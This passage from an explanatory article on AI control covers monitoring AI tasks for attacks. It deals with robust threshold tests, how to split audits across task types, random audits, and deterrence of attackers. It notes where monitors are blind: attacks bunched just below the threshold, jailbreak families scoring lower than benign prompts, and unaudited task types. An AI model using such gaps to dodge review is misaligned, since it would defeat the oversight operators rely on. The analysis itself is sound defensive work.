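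Huber's test matters more when a monitor combines several scores. Suppose it evaluates each user by multiplying the ratio p₁/p₀ across all their tasks. A single score of −2 then outweighs two scores of 3, because it is such strong evidence of innocence. Huber clips the ratio so that no single observation can dominate. If the ratio is kept from falling below 0.26, one score of 3 outweighs any one low score. *Robust likelihood ratio tests* (2024) extends the idea to tests that keep their false-positive guarantee however long the operator watches, even if the contamination changes in response to earlier data.

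Later work defined the set of possible distributions in ways other than contamination. Levy (2007), in *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance*, considered all distributions within a given relative entropy of the assumed ones. According to *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026), recent research has linked such tests with distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the decision with the best worst-case result over a set of distributions. Wasserstein distance is one way to define this set. It is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one distribution into another.

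The guaranteed detection rate depends heavily on the type of distance. Suppose each set is just large enough to include attacks with a mean of 2, and the threshold stays at 2.33. The guaranteed rate is then 37% with total variation, 27% with relative entropy and zero with Wasserstein distance. Lowering every score by 1 is a Wasserstein distance of 1, so that set allows any change with an average movement of up to 1. Moving only the detected attacks to just below the threshold takes an average movement of 0.82, so the set also includes attacks that are never detected.

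### Averaging over plausible attacks

Worst-case rules ignore how likely each possibility is. The operator can instead give each plausible distribution a weight and average the detection rates. With equal weights on means of 3, 2 and 1, the threshold of 2.33 gives

(75% + 37% + 9%) / 3 ≈ 40%.

This rule requires the most information, because the operator must justify the weights as well as the list of possibilities. Incidents at similar organisations could help in choosing the weights, but much would depend on the operator's judgement. Weights of 60%, 30% and 10% raise the average to 57%, and the reverse order lowers it to 24%.

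An average of 40% can also mislead. If all real attacks come from one of the three distributions, the detection rate will stay at 75%, 37% or 9%. An operator who would find 9% disastrous can average a function of the detection rate that penalises low values more heavily. Song, Dulek and Gezici (2025) solve this more general problem in *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework*. When the benign distribution is known, their optimal rules compare a weighted likelihood ratio with a single cut-off.

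The table compares the rules. The last column shows how many benign tasks reviewers would have to audit each day for the guarantee, or the average, to reach 75%.

| Assumption about real attacks | Detection at 2.33 | Benign audits a day for 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Same scores as the red team's | 75% | 1,000 |
| Normal scores with a mean of at least 2 | at least 37% | 9,200 |
| Total variation of at most 0.38 | at least 37% | impossible without auditing everything |
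| At most 20% of an unknown kind | at least 60% | 7,100 |
| Any mix of families with means 3, 2 and 1 | at least 9% | 37,200 |
| Means of 3, 2 and 1 equally likely | 40% on average | 13,600 |

### When the audit budget is fixed

All six rows start from the same threshold, 2.33. It remains the best choice under all of these assumptions if reviewers can examine 1,000 tasks a day and a higher score always means a higher risk. Attack data can't improve on that choice, but they can show whether it catches enough attacks. An operator who needs to catch half of all attacks can keep the present staff if at most a fifth of attacks are unfamiliar. If the mean attack score could be as low as 2, the operator has to lower the threshold to 2.0 and more than double the staff to audit the 2,300 benign tasks a day that exceed it.

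The argument fails if some attacks score unusually low. Suppose one attack in ten comes from a family with a mean score of −2, and the others score like the red team's. The weighted likelihood ratio is then high at both ends of the scale. The best allocation of 1,000 audits uses about 40 on tasks that score below −3.4, which catches about 9% of the unusual family instead of almost none. An operator would need specific evidence of such a family to justify this allocation. Such families are possible, since HiddenDetect ranked one family of jailbreaks below nearly all benign prompts.

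### Dividing the audits among task types

Knowledge about attacks also helps decide which tasks the reviewers should read. Suppose the running example has its original task mix and attacks are spread evenly over coding, data analysis and system administration, but those in system administration do ten times as much harm. As before, we assume that benign scores are normally distributed within each task type and that attacks score the same in all three.

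Audits are best divided so that one more audit would prevent the same amount of harm in each type. System administration then gets about 855 audits a day instead of 420, data analysis 75 instead of 300, and coding 70 instead of 280. Detection rises from 75% to 87% in system administration and falls to between 57% and 59% in the other two types. Reviewers catch fewer attacks overall, 68% instead of 75%, but the attacks they catch account for 82% of the harm instead of 75%.

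Not every audit takes the same amount of time. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019), which models the auditing of security alerts, writes the budget as

Σ (audit probability × time per audit × number of alerts) ≤ B,

with one term for each type of alert and B as the total time. If a system-administration task takes twice as long to review as the others, the new division no longer fits in the day. Reviewers may also lack the right skills. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for this by limiting each inspector to certain targets.

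Attackers may also respond to how audits are divided. *Audit Games* (2013) models a defender who can't audit every target and commits to a probability of auditing each one. The attacker then picks the target that suits them best. Against an attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible, the operator in our example should give system administration all 1,000 audits. Even then, the monitor misses 11% of attacks there, and because those attacks are ten times as harmful, each one still does more expected damage than a coding attack that nobody looks for.

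That would leave 95% of the traffic unaudited, which seems reckless if some attackers have other aims or can't access servers. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) proposes limiting the audit budget for each type of alert and randomising the order in which reviewers work through the types, so attackers can't predict where the budget will run out.

### Random audits below the threshold

An operator can also set aside some audits for tasks that the monitor hasn't flagged. Suppose reviewers use 800 of their 1,000 audits on the highest-scoring tasks and the other 200 on tasks chosen at random from the rest. The threshold rises to 2.41, and every task below it has a 0.2% chance of review.

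| Mean attack score | All 1,000 audits by score | 800 by score, 200 at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 72% |
| 2 | 37% | 34% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 8.1% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| −1 | 0.04% | 0.23% |

Random audits find more attacks only when attacks score lower than benign tasks. Even an operator who follows the worst-case rule for contamination would rarely choose them, because at this budget they improve the guaranteed detection rate only if more than 92% of real attacks could be of an unknown kind. The stronger reasons for random audits are that they show what the monitor misses and may deter attackers.

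Random audits can put a limit on the miss rate without assuming anything about how attacks score, which audits of flagged tasks can't do. Over a year, reviewers would read 73,000 unflagged tasks. If they found no attacks, the 95% upper limit on missed attacks would be about 4.1 a day. Among the flagged tasks, they would find about 1.4 attacks a day if the red-team estimate is right. The detection rate would then be at least 1.4/(1.4 + 4.1), or roughly 26%. This guarantee is weak and requires reviewers to recognise the attacks they read, but it comes from real traffic.

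Tax authorities use the same combination. The US Internal Revenue Service chooses most of its audits by estimated risk, and uses a small random sample to estimate how much tax goes unpaid across the population. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) found that making even 10% of the audits random could reduce the bias in such estimates by a factor of more than 2.5. Errors in tax returns are far more common than two in 100,000, so a tax authority learns much more from a random sample than our operator would. The paper also warns that poorly allocated random audits can burden taxpayers unnecessarily. Our operator's random reviews would similarly delay customers whose tasks are harmless.

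Deterring attacks is a separate aim from detecting them. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants to discourage violations and detect those that still happen. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses how an inspector can benefit from announcing a strategy and committing to it. An operator could announce that any task may be audited but keep the threshold secret.

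Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study how often a benefits agency or lender should check claims. A false claim has an expected value of

payment − (audit probability) × (penalty).

In one example from Das and colleagues, an honest low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2 and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. Lying isn't worthwhile if the agency audits more than a quarter of high claims. At exactly a quarter, applicants do equally well by lying or being honest, and Das and colleagues assume that they do whatever is worst for the agency. The agency should therefore audit slightly more than a quarter of high claims.

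By the same formula, a 0.2% chance of review deters a single attack only if the penalty is more than 500 times the gain. Repeated attacks are riskier for the attacker, since someone who makes 350 attacks that all score below the threshold has about an even chance that reviewers will read at least one of them. The argument also assumes that the attacker knows about the audits and wants to avoid the penalty. That may be true of a customer who could lose an account, but it is less clear that it is true of an AI system.

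### Objections to worst-case rules

Worst-case rules can require far more audits than the added protection justifies. In the table, moving from the red-team estimate to a guarantee against the worst of three families raises the number of audits 37-fold. Fauß and colleagues call it over-robustification when uncertainty sets are so large that the test no longer works well under normal conditions.

A rule that minimizes the worst-case loss can unexpectedly give up on the hardest attacks. Suppose, as before, that one percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten points of misses. If the mean attack score could be anywhere from 1 to 3, the rule sets the threshold at 2.80 instead of 2.27, because catching attacks with a mean of 1 would cause too many false alarms. This reduces the worst-case loss by 2% but raises the loss by 28% if the red-team estimate is right, an exchange few operators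 would accept.

Fauß and colleagues reply that good performance under a wide range of conditions can be worth more than the best performance under ideal ones. Their example is a smoke detector that has to work for years in a dusty basement, where its sensitivity in the laboratory is irrelevant. They add that a designer should look at performance across the whole set, not only at its worst member. This is a good defence when robustness takes little extra work, as it does when a monitor only clips a likelihood ratio, but it is weaker when robustness requires thousands of additional audits a day.

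Critics also say that the worst cases are too contrived to happen, and some researchers have narrowed their sets of distributions for this reason. *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test* (2026) reports an observation by Dabak and Johnson that leaving out distributions with abrupt changes may suit practical problems better. But operators should be careful about ruling out a distribution because it looks strange. In the worst case for Wasserstein distance, attacks pile up just below the threshold. The scores of one attack family on Llama-2 were bunched there in the jailbreak tests, although nobody had designed those attacks to evade the detector.

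The most serious objection is that the size of the set is arbitrary. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) points out that Huber's clipping limits depend on ε and that nobody can estimate ε when the contaminating distribution is unspecified, so it proposes a test that doesn't need it. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) construct cases where slightly underestimating ε makes the sum of the two error rates approach 1 as the sample grows, which is no better than guessing. A slight overestimate can greatly increase the number of observations the test needs. Their results concern tests that combine many observations, and the examples are extreme by design.

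For a threshold on single tasks, the guaranteed detection rate falls by 0.75 percentage points for each point of contamination. The number of audits is much more sensitive to contamination. To guarantee 75% detection, reviewers have to audit 2,100 benign tasks a day if 10% of attacks could be unfamiliar and 7,100 if 20% could be. If 25% could be, the only way to guarantee 75% detection is to flag every task.

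Fauß and colleagues argue that designers should choose the set of distributions based on an honest assessment of the uncertainty, and that robust methods force them to make that assessment explicit. Relying on the red-team estimate alone amounts to choosing a set that contains a single distribution. With a fixed budget, a poorly chosen set does limited damage, because the threshold stays at 2.33 and only the stated guarantee is wrong. Before hiring reviewers based on that guarantee, an operator should check how the number of reviewers required changes under several plausible sets.
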